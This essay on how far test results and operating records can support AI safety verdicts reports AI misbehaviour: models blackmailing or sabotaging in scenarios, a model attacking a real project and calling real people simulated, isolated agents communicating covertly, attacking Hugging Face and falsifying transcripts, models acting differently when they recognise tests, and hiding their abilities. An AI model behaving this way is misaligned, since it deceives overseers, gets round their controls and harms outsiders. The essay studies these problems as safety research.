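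The benchmark's answer to a question about rheumatic fever came from a 2017 review, but the Australian guideline had changed in 2020, so the benchmark was marking 19 of the 28 models wrong for giving the current rule. Correcting the answer gave the leading model one more point and moved it further from a "fail". If the model kept scoring 92.7%, it would now take about 350 questions to show that it was below 95%, up from about 205 before the correction.

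Epstein points out that his rule sets no maximum number of questions, so checking the verdict after each new batch would inflate the error rate. The best of 28 models is also likely to have had some luck. Pocock's method could correct for the repeated checks, and retesting the winner on fresh questions would correct for the luck. Neither would catch another outdated answer in the key, which nobody has yet independently reviewed. If two of the leading model's 127 answers marked correct turned out to be wrong, the verdict would go back to "fail".

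## Why open-ended behaviour keeps the verdict open

When we calculate how safe a system is from clean test results, we assume that the test tasks are a fair sample of the real ones and that the system behaves the same way when it recognises a test. Aviation engineers can usually defend both assumptions because they know what their systems are for and how they work, but developers of general-purpose AI often can't defend either.

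### What classical assurance takes for granted

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides the traditional process into eight steps. Engineers first describe the system's surroundings, which for an autopilot include the aircraft, the weather and the ways each sensor can fail. They then state what the system should do there, work out how it could cause harm, write safety requirements, and check that the requirements deal with every hazard. Finally, they specify how the system will work, verify that the finished product meets the requirements, and put all this into a safety case.

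Most steps depend on an earlier list. Engineers need a list of hazards to check that the requirements deal with every hazard, and they need to know where the system will operate to draw up that list. The list needn't name every situation individually, since an engineer can cover infinitely many airspeeds by showing that a property holds across the whole range.

Machine learning makes it hard to specify how a system works and to verify it, because the developer has no detailed account of what the training produced. General-purpose models add a further difficulty because other companies build them into many kinds of product. The model's developer doesn't know the surroundings it will operate in, and so can't properly carry out the first five steps either. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the companies building the products must do that work. Similarly, the US aviation regulator certifies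 aeroplanes, engines and propellers but never software by itself.

Understanding a design also makes its test results stronger evidence of safety. A failure-free test alone gives only a 50% chance that an equally long period of use will also be failure-free. According to Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, engineers who are already 95% confident that the design has no faults can expect a failure-free period ten times as long as the test. An AI developer without comparable grounds for confidence in the model can't expect this, and so has to rely more on testing even though each test provides less evidence.

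### Trusting the model or guarding it

Bloomfield and Rushby contrast two ways to build a safety case around AI. From the trustworthiness perspective, developers try to show that the model itself behaves acceptably, through careful training, built-in refusals and testing. From the dependability perspective, engineers assume the model will sometimes fail and surround it with simpler components they can assure by conventional means. For example, a small program could check every command an AI agent issues and block any that would delete a customer's records.

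For the agent that will handle a million tasks a day, 10,000 clean test tasks left an upper bound of 300 severe failures a day. A guard that stopped all but one in 1,000 of these failures would lower the bound to about 110 a year. To lower it to one a year, the guard could miss no more than one in about 110,000. That is demanding, but engineers can read and analyse a short program in ways they can't analyse the model. These figures assume that the guard's misses are unrelated to what the agent does, but an agent that keeps trying different routes to its goal will eventually try one the guard doesn't cover.

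Many guards also need AI. A guard for a self-driving car has to recognise pedestrians, and a guard that blocks misleading emails has to interpret them. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore treat the two perspectives as ends of a spectrum, and suggest guarding the guards with successively simpler systems. They harshly criticise safety frameworks that rely on red-teaming and further training of the same model, comparing this to "the fox guarding the henhouse". Supporters of the trustworthiness perspective can fairly answer that for harms such as bad medical advice, a simple guard has nothing to check. But a developer who relies on the model's good behaviour has to make a claim about everything it might do.

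### What nobody can list

Five features of general-purpose AI make such a claim hard to support. Some create graduated doubt, which more evidence of the same kind reduces, while others create noetic doubt about whether the evidence is relevant to the claim at all.

General-purpose models have no full specification. An autopilot holding altitude should keep the aircraft within a stated range, but nobody can write an equally precise rule for giving good advice. Analysts traditionally ask what would happen if each of a system's outputs were late, wrong or absent. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that for AI they may also have to ask what would happen if an output were a lie, biased or offensive. Reasonable people will disagree about which outputs fit those descriptions. More testing under the same scoring rule can't remove this doubt, because if the rule leaves out a kind of harm, even a million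 passes provide no information about it.

More testing can gradually reduce most of the doubt that comes from unlimited inputs. If testers draw tasks at random from the stream the agent will face in use, more tasks give a tighter bound on its failure rate, and statisticians can estimate how much remains unseen. More random samples from that stream won't resolve the doubt if the stream later changes, or if an attacker picks inputs because testers are unlikely to have tried them.

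Customers may also connect new tools after the tests are over. An agent with access to a payment system is a different system from the one the developer tested, so more results from the old version won't help. The developer could in principle retest the agent with each set of tools, but 20 optional tools allow over a million combinations. Safety training has the same problem. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models to behave well almost entirely on conversations without tools. This had been enough for models used mainly for chat, but it was not enough once the models could act through tools.

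Some harm may build up only over long use. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes someone who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer may be sympathetic and harmless, but months of them could make the person less willing to consider other explanations. The paper offers this as a possibility to investigate and doesn't claim that it is common. It also cites studies in which AI companions briefly reduced loneliness. The doubt is noetic for a test that scores answers one at a time and largely graduated for a study that follows users over months, but the developer may have replaced the model by the time a year-long study ends.

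Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested. This doubt also concerns the limits of our knowledge, and it has become the most troublesome of the five.

### Do good results carry over?

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether a good test result holds outside the test. They used three fictional scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of runs on average.

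The researchers then trained copies of the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well, which lowered the rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. When the example answers also explained why the unethical option was wrong, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with roughly three times as much training material. This sort of training did not reduce misbehaviour on a broader automated audit that covered other kinds of situation. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

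Other copies were trained on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice. These copies matched the best result on the three scenarios with one twenty-eighth of the training data, even though the conversations looked nothing like the test. They also did better on the broader audit.

The meaning of a 1% misbehaviour rate depends on how the developer achieved it. If the developer trained the model on scenarios like those in the test, the score mainly shows that the model learned those scenarios, and adding more of them to the test won't show how it behaves elsewhere. The same score is evidence that good behaviour has spread to new situations if the developer never trained on anything similar. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like the test and had a blackmail rate close to zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much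 more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

Small details of a scenario can also affect the result. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so a tester who used only the real name would have underestimated the problem, however many runs they did.

The advice experiment is encouraging for developers because it shows that good behaviour can carry over. Outsiders who see only the score can't tell what kind of training produced it, so developers should publish which tests resemble their training material.

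### When the model recognises the test

Models are fairly good at spotting tests. In 2025, Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to identify which came from tests. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for people.

Recognition matters only if it changes behaviour. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a share *s* of dangerous agents recognise every test and then pass as often as safe ones. Repeated passes soon rule out the other dangerous agents, but they can never distinguish these from safe ones. However many tests the agent passes, the chance that it is dangerous stays above

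0.1*s* / (0.9 + 0.1*s*).

If *s* is 20%, that floor is 2.2%, which is below the 4.8% at which deploying stops being the better choice in the earlier example. If *s* is 60%, the floor is 6.3%, and no number of passes would justify deployment. The dividing line is at *s* = 45%, and we can't tell from the passes which side of it we are on.

There is evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In 2025, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models not to break rules covertly, and o3's rate of covert rule-breaking fell from 13% to 0.4% on tests unlike its training. But they also showed by experiment that the models acted covertly less often when they thought they were being tested, and they could not rule out that some of the improvement came from better recognition of tests.

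The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) met the same difficulty when it investigated an incident in its own laboratory. In July 2026 it gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a hacking exercise with internet access. The model attacked a real, unrelated software project and treated the project's maintainer as a character in the simulation. AISI (2026) reports that the attack did no real-world harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

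In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with simulated tools. They took the model's working summary from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, and let the model continue. After about four additions, when asked directly about the maintainer, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Yet even after 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

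A tester who had only questioned the model would have been badly misled. More questions of the same kind would have produced more good answers, so this is an unusually clear case of noetic doubt.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
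|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Anthropic's models seem to have improved a great deal since Mythos 5, but the newer Claude models also mention far more often that they might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests.

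The 32% figure may also overstate how often GPT-6 Astra would attack in a real network. It wrote in 89% of runs that its tools were returning made-up results, and it may have attacked because it had concluded that nobody could get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend taking such behaviour seriously, because Mythos 5 just as readily called real people simulated.

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because it judged an attack to be harmful or outside its task, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. A zero that depends on practical obstacles is likely to disappear when a more capable model can overcome them more easily. The rates of 0%, 7% and 32% for OpenAI's successive models fit that explanation.

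Models don't always write down that they suspect a test, so Anthropic also looks for signs of suspicion in their internal activity. An evaluation-awareness score of six or more out of ten means that an internal belief about being tested shaped one of the model's choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that 43% of audit transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The post mainly criticises Anthropic for publishing almost nothing about whether the belief made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. That criticism is right, because recognising tests doesn't make the results misleading if the model behaves the same way in real use.

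### Weak results from a capable model

Safety claims are often claims that a model can't do something. Such a claim fails if the testers didn't bring out everything the model can do, either because they lacked the skill or because the model held back.

Ordinary gaps in elicitation are large. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues surveyed ways to improve a finished model, such as better prompts, tools and small amounts of extra training. Most raised benchmark results more than using five times the training compute would have, and some more than using twenty times would have. A developer who tests a model without these aids is measuring performance well below what customers may soon get from it.

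The number and length of attempts also matter. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. If AISI had seen only three of those ten attempts, picked at random, there would have been a 29% chance that none of them succeeded. AISI plots each model's progress against the number of tokens (short pieces of text) it may process, up to 100 million, to show how the result depends on that limit.

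This doubt shrinks gradually as long as the testers keep improving, but outside testers don't always get the chance. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some had only days with a new model in 2026 instead of the weeks they used to have, and many had to share a single connection with a usage cap.

If a model underperforms on purpose, more tests of the same kind will give more of the same weak results. Taylor and colleagues at AISI studied this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team trained five models, some of which hid their abilities under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify those models but couldn't do so reliably. These models imitated a weaker model convincingly, so studying their answers didn't expose them. Methods that examined their internal activity were promising but not dependable.

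A little training did work, and a single correct demonstration of the task was enough to bring the hidden abilities back. The same training sometimes also improved models that hadn't been hiding anything, so an improvement didn't show that a model had been hiding abilities. This matters less for a safety claim, because the developer mainly needs to know what the model can do, not why its score improved. Training on demonstrations also requires testers who can do the task themselves, which becomes harder as models overtake them.

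Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins its argument about misaligned models with the claim that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Its list of limitations includes the possibility that these capabilities are stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than Anthropic believes.

### When testers are wrong about the test

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks, and meant each to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 of the agents had discovered a way to communicate. METR counted over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how OpenAI would score their work. Many had tasks that were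 unintentionally impossible.

The incident undermines the test's results as well as its security, because agents that share discoveries are no longer independent trials. Under the usual correction for related results, 1,200 runs with a correlation of 0.1 provide about as much evidence as ten independent runs. Agents had also falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, so the records were not fully reliable. METR's staff had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

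To find out whether the agents were isolated, somebody had to check the network itself or look for messages between agents. No number of further runs on the same network would have established that they were isolated.

In four incidents, Claude models gained access to real companies' systems during exercises. The instructions told the models they had no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had connected them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic searched for other cases. The first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents but missed the fourth because it left out the set of transcripts that contained it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. This search found all four known incidents and no others as severe.

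Finding the known cases again is good evidence that the wider search worked, for the same reason that a tester should check a scoring program on a known failure. This result is weaker evidence that the search would find incidents that leave different traces.

All these incidents happened during testing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues in the Axios article that a capable misaligned model could cause harm during training or internal tests, before anyone decides whether to release it. If he is right, developers need a safety verdict before they run the tests meant to support it.

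### How quickly a verdict expires

After Mythos Preview completed the weakly defended network in April, AISI built harder ones. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported in December that GPT-5.6 Sol had never broken into it, while both Astra models had done so in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the newer model succeeded 12 times out of 12. Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reports that AISI had expected the network to remain unbroken "for a lot longer".

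The models were tested with their safeguards switched off and nobody defending the network, so the tests don't show what an ordinary user could do against a well-staffed company. They are still strong evidence of ability, because one success refutes the claim that a model can't do something. Even a long run of failures would only make that claim more plausible.

A second tester found a similar jump on different tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol on finding and exploiting unknown flaws in real software and hardware:

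| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The result for GPT-5.6 Sol is still true, but any verdict that treated it as a fact about AI in general is out of date. If a hospital connected its records to an AI agent in the summer because the best available models couldn't break into a well-protected network, that reason stopped holding when a better model arrived, even though neither the hospital nor its agent had changed. OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as below its highest level of cyber risk, but could not rule out that level for Astra.

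Only the Elite row still separates what these models can do from what they can't. Testers will soon learn little about new models from the other rows, just as they now learn little about the strongest models from Zero Energy.

### Looking inside the model

If a model's behaviour in tests is poor evidence of its behaviour elsewhere, researchers can instead examine how the model works. Interpretability researchers try to read a model's internal activity, hoping to see what it is doing when its words don't show it. A reliable method would address doubts that testing can't, such as whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test.

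In 2025 Anthropic tried a version of this on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its researchers suppressed some of the internal signals associated with being in a test, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often. This directly checked whether recognising a test affects the model's behaviour, which no amount of ordinary testing could have done.

Understanding a whole model has proved much harder. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how their team at Google DeepMind moved in 2025 from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where it could measure progress. Anthropic's team has made a similar change and now concentrates on work likely to help safety within 18 months, including tools for monitoring models in use (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Lindsey does not consider those tools reliable enough yet to be a main defence.

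They may be needed sooner than that. Testers have relied heavily on reading models' written reasoning, as AISI did in its replay. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Tools that read a model's internal activity also need to be tested. Researchers can train a model to have a known flaw and see whether the tool finds it. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that its pre-release audits could catch models trained to sabotage the company overtly. A model that hid its intentions would be a more convincing test, but the result would still apply only to the kinds of flaws the researchers had thought to plant. For now, interpretability can reduce a specific doubt about a specific result, but it can't provide the near-complete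 understanding that aviation engineers rely on.

### What a proof would prove

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many cases, so it seems like the natural answer to unlimited inputs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes three components: a model of the world, a formal statement of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks that the AI's actions satisfy the statement within that model.

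Bloomfield and Rushby count this as only three of their eight steps. It leaves out hazard analysis, checking that the safety requirements deal with every hazard, and the overall safety case. They consider these the most important and failure-prone parts of the process. Supporters might reply that engineers who build a formal model of the world have to write down their assumptions, which others can then challenge.

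Still, a guarantee holds only in the world that its model describes. Suppose OpenAI's engineers had proved that its test agents couldn't communicate. The proof would have relied on a description of the network. In fact, the agents communicated through a shared service that nobody had designed to keep its users apart. If the description had left out that possibility, the proof would have been valid and the agents would have communicated anyway. A proof removes doubt about the reasoning, so the doubt that remains is about whether we understand the world well enough to model it correctly.

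Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page reports, however, that language models are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale. This helps most with conventional software, including the guards that Bloomfield and Rushby want to put around AI. A developer could aim to prove that every command from the agent goes through a certain check before reaching the customer database, but proving that the agent never gives cruel advice would require a formal definition of cruelty.

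### Would a narrower use be enough?

Instead of making claims about everything a model might do, a developer could deploy the agent for one job and assess it only for that job. Engineers already limit self-driving cars to an operational design domain, such as certain roads in good weather, and nuclear engineers keep a reactor within fixed limits on temperature and pressure.

The safety claim becomes assessable again if the agent may only change customers' postal addresses. In this version, the agent can read messages and fill in a form with fixed fields, and a conventional program checks that the request came from the right account. The developer can then list the main hazards, such as sending a parcel to the wrong house or revealing where someone lives. The possible actions are few enough to analyse, and the test tasks can come from real requests. Users may still phrase a message in endless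 ways, but the worst possible result is a wrong or leaked address.

The reply fails when nothing enforces the limit. In AISI's replay, a written instruction not to attack reduced attacks from every run to 3 runs in 25, which is still far too many. OpenAI and Anthropic were wrong about the technical limits they believed they had in place. Narrowing the use therefore replaces a claim about the model with a claim about the boundary around it. That is usually an improvement, because engineers can inspect a boundary, attack it and sometimes prove things about it.

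Narrowing some uses in this way would defeat their purpose. People want a general assistant because they don't know what they will ask it next, and an agent that writes software needs to run programs that nobody has seen before. Even if a developer restricts what such a system can access, they can't list everything it might do.

The limits also tend to loosen. A company whose agent handles addresses well will want it to issue refunds, then to negotiate with suppliers, and each extension may look too small to justify a new safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that people adapt to systems and use them in ways their designers didn't intend. An agent that started with one form and one check may have twenty tools a year later, while the company still relies on a verdict that covered only address changes.

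## What operating experience adds

A company that has used a system for a year can judge its safety from real jobs, without having to argue that test tasks resemble them. That record is good evidence about the next year as long as the system and its work stay roughly the same. But the company has to put the system into service to get the record, so people sometimes have to decide whether to deploy a system partly to find out how safe it is.

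### The chance that there is nothing to find

Engineers who took care over a design expect a longer failure-free period than a clean run alone would justify, and Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, show how to include this confidence in the calculation. Let *p* be the probability that the system has no faults that could cause the failure in question, and *f* the rate at which it fails if it does have them. The chance that it survives *n* independent uses is

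*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)ⁿ.

The first term covers a system with nothing wrong with it, and the second covers a faulty system that has been lucky so far.

Suppose *p* is 0.9, *f* is one in a million and *n* is one million. A faulty system then has a 37% chance of surviving, so the overall chance of survival is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.37, or about 94%. Over ten million uses, a faulty system would almost certainly fail, but the overall chance would still be 90%, and it can't fall below that however long the system runs. Rushby calls this the only credible scientific account he knows of how certification works in practice.

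The weak point is the estimate of *p*. Strigini and Povyakalo note that people judge probabilities well when they get quick feedback, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do, but that experts in critical software see few systems and rarely learn their true failure rates. Expensive development does not guarantee reliable software. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

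Both examples come from *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), who doubt that anyone could have much confidence that a driverless car for public roads has no faults. They suggest instead using confidence that its accident rate is below some very low figure. A limit of one accident per 100 million kilometres adds at most a 1% risk over the first million kilometres, so the formula remains a good approximation for early trials. The approximation gets worse as the distance grows.

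### Assuming the worst about the rest

Nobody knows *f* either. Standard Bayesian methods require assessors to assign a probability to every possible failure rate before they see the operating record, and few could justify all of those probabilities. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only what they can justify, such as *p*. It then uses whichever set of probabilities consistent with those inputs gives the most pessimistic prediction.

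The worst case is a fault rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but common enough to cause a failure soon. Suppose assessors are 90% confident that a system has no faults, it has completed a million uses without failure, and they want to predict the next million. A fault that causes one failure in 1,000 uses would already have shown up, while one that causes one in a trillion would hardly ever show up in the next million. The worst rate is about 0.7 failures per million uses, which gives a fault a 49% chance of staying hidden during the first million uses and a 51% chance of appearing in the second million. At that rate, the system has a 97.4% chance of getting through the next million without failure.

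If an assessor assumes that any faulty system must fail often, a short record without failures will look like proof that the system has no faults, even though the assumption might seem cautious. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that naive attempts at caution can produce over-optimistic results.

The table gives the worst-case chance of no failures for two levels of initial confidence, calculated with Strigini and Povyakalo's method.

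| Length of future use compared with the clean record | 50% confident of no faults | 90% confident of no faults |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth as long | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Equally long | 82.8% | 97.4% |
| 5 times as long | 65.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 times as long | 59.6% | 92.7% |
| 100 times as long | 51.6% | 90.5% |

A failure-free record is very informative about a future period of similar length but adds almost nothing about one a hundred times longer. The AI agent that completed 10,000 test tasks without a failure and is planned to handle a million on its first day is in the bottom row of the table. Limiting it to 10,000 tasks that day would move it up to the second row.

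### How far would a driverless car have to drive?

Driverless cars are the best-studied case. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) starts from the American rate of 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

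Even a fleet as safe as human drivers would eventually be involved in deaths. To estimate its death rate to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough evidence that the fleet matches human drivers on injuries.

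Derek Jones, a software researcher, called the 400-year figure silly in a 2025 discussion on a safety engineers' mailing list, because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass operation, and that 100,000 cars already amount to mass operation. Aviation regulators can see in hindsight that most types of airliner have had few accidents, but when they certify a new type, they have to judge whether it will be one of the rare ones that kill many passengers before engineers fix the design.

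Confidence gained before road testing can reduce the test distance needed. Bishop and colleagues report that 69 million miles without a death would be enough for someone already 90% confident that the cars were a hundred times safer than the target. Going from 90% to 95% confidence means raising the odds from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1, a factor of 2.1. Driving 69 million miles without a death provides that factor because the much safer car would have a 99% chance of doing so, while a car only slightly worse than human drivers would have a 47% chance. But 90% is a lot of confidence to require in so safe a car before it has driven far, and most of the final 95% comes from that initial confidence.

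### A good average and a newly found failure

In September 2026 Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, published an analysis of the 271 million driverless miles its cars had covered through June. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, reports that Waymo's cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the company's figure for the reduction as 82%. Together, the two figures imply about 185 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026. Chance could easily move the 185 up or down by 27, but it can't explain a difference of 841.

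A biased comparison could undermine the verdict, and more miles wouldn't correct the bias. Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, warns in the same discussion as Jones against comparing cars in low-risk conditions with averages that include high-risk ones. An outside check is more useful here than another 100 million miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, studied about 50 million Waymo miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The institute counted a different kind of crash over fewer miles, so its 68% doesn't have to match Waymo's 82%, but its finding makes the company's result harder to dismiss as self-serving.

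The record provides much weaker evidence about deaths. At the average American rate, about three deaths would be expected in 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, the record would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles.

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on US Route 101 (Technopolis News, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*, 2026), and a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles. The department called the repeated incursions "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets. It told Fortune that the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries (*Waymo says its robotaxis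 crash far less than humans…*, 2026).

Because nobody was hurt, the incidents could not affect the injury statistics. Even if such a fault had caused an injury crash every ten million miles, the number of injury crashes would have risen from about 185 to 212, and the improvement over human drivers would have fallen only from 82% to 79%. A serious fault in a rare situation may barely change an average over so many miles, and the behavior of three cars in a construction zone is weak evidence about that average. So someone choosing between a robotaxi and a taxi driver for a trip across town should still look mainly at the average, but someone repairing a freeway has good reason to care more about the new failure. The ban reflected this difference by still allowing Waymo to carry passengers on city streets.

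The incidents were also evidence about Waymo's repairs, since the company had taken corrective steps after similar incidents in May and the problem came back. Bishop and colleagues warn that engineers can't assume that fixing defects in a machine-learning system will lower its failure rate; the rate may just fluctuate. It therefore makes sense that the department will keep the restriction until Waymo shows that its corrections work.

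Operators can learn from failures only if they record enough detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that decides whether to overrule a car's planned move. In its example, the monitor makes four mistakes in 50,000 decisions, two of them needless interventions and two missed dangers. If the log records only that there were four failures, an assessor can't tell how many were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad found that even cautious use of such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. A detailed log still leaves some doubt, because when the monitor makes the car brake and nothing happens, someone has to work out whether the car would otherwise have crashed.

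### Gathering evidence in stages

Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, describe how developers can resolve the remaining uncertainty about safety only by deploying the cars, but the uncertainty is too great to justify deploying them. The usual solution is to start small and expand somewhat after each accident-free period. Bishop and colleagues calculate that if a regulator starts with 80% confidence that a car is safe enough and wants at least a 90% chance of no accident in each step, each step can include three times as much driving as the whole record so far. A company could run one car for a month, three cars the next month and nine the month after. If there were no accidents, those 13 car-months would be enough to justify keeping the nine cars on the road for about another four months.

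A growing fleet uses up this allowance faster. Suppose each clean mile justifies five more. After a clean year, a fleet of constant size can continue for another five years, but a fleet that grows steadily from the start can continue for only about a year and a half, because more cars are using the allowance.

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, with less review by doctors as it treats more patients. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

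If the doctors find no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, they can rule out an error rate above about 3% with 95% confidence. Finding none in the first 500 would lower that limit to 0.6%. An AI that got one prescription in 100 wrong would have a 37% chance of getting through the first 100 without an error, but less than a 1% chance of getting through 500. The benefit of the weekly checks depends on how many prescriptions they cover. If doctors then checked 20 a week and found no errors for a year, the limit would fall to about 0.2%, provided the AI stayed the same.

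Whether these figures are good enough depends on the drugs. If the true error rate were 3%, about 12 of the 400 patients in the second stage would get a wrong prescription before a doctor noticed. That may be acceptable for acne creams, which patients can usually stop using without lasting harm, but not for a drug that could kill someone who should never have taken it. The reviews can also miss errors, because a doctor who reads the same description as the AI can see whether the prescription fits it but may not notice that the patient described the rash badly. Finding those errors would require following up with patients.

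### Does an update erase the record?

Critics can object that a good record usually belongs to an earlier version of the system now in use. Waymo's 271 million miles cover a series of software versions, and AI developers often replace a model within months. The agent would need to work for about three years without a severe failure to show, with 95% confidence, that it fails severely no more than once a year. If the developer replaced it after three months and it had completed some 90 million tasks without a severe failure, the upper bound would still be about 12 severe failures a year, and the new version would then start its own record.

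Discarding the old record would be too strict if there is good reason to think the change did not make the system less safe. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much of a record still counts when the same car moves from winter to summer driving. In its example, which assumes 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure count for about as much as 120 in summer. More winter driving helps less and less, because it can't remove the doubt about whether the two seasons are comparable.

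Software updates make it harder to judge a system's safety from operating experience. An engineer who adds a rule to a conventional program can often show which parts the change affects, while further training can change a model's behaviour almost anywhere. If a developer's earlier versions all turned out to be safe, that is evidence about the developer's methods and can raise confidence in the next version before release. The next version could still be the exception, so it makes sense to release updates in stages and keep the old version ready in case the new one fails.

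### Who bears the risk?

Staged release is an experiment on the people who meet the system first. An acne patient can decline to take part, but a road worker can't avoid sharing a freeway with driverless cars. Strigini mentions another report from RAND, the research organisation where Kalra and Paddock worked, that favoured rapid adoption so that roads would become much safer sooner. Rapid adoption would expose people today to some risk for the benefit of people later. Delay also leads to deaths, but that doesn't settle who should take the risk.

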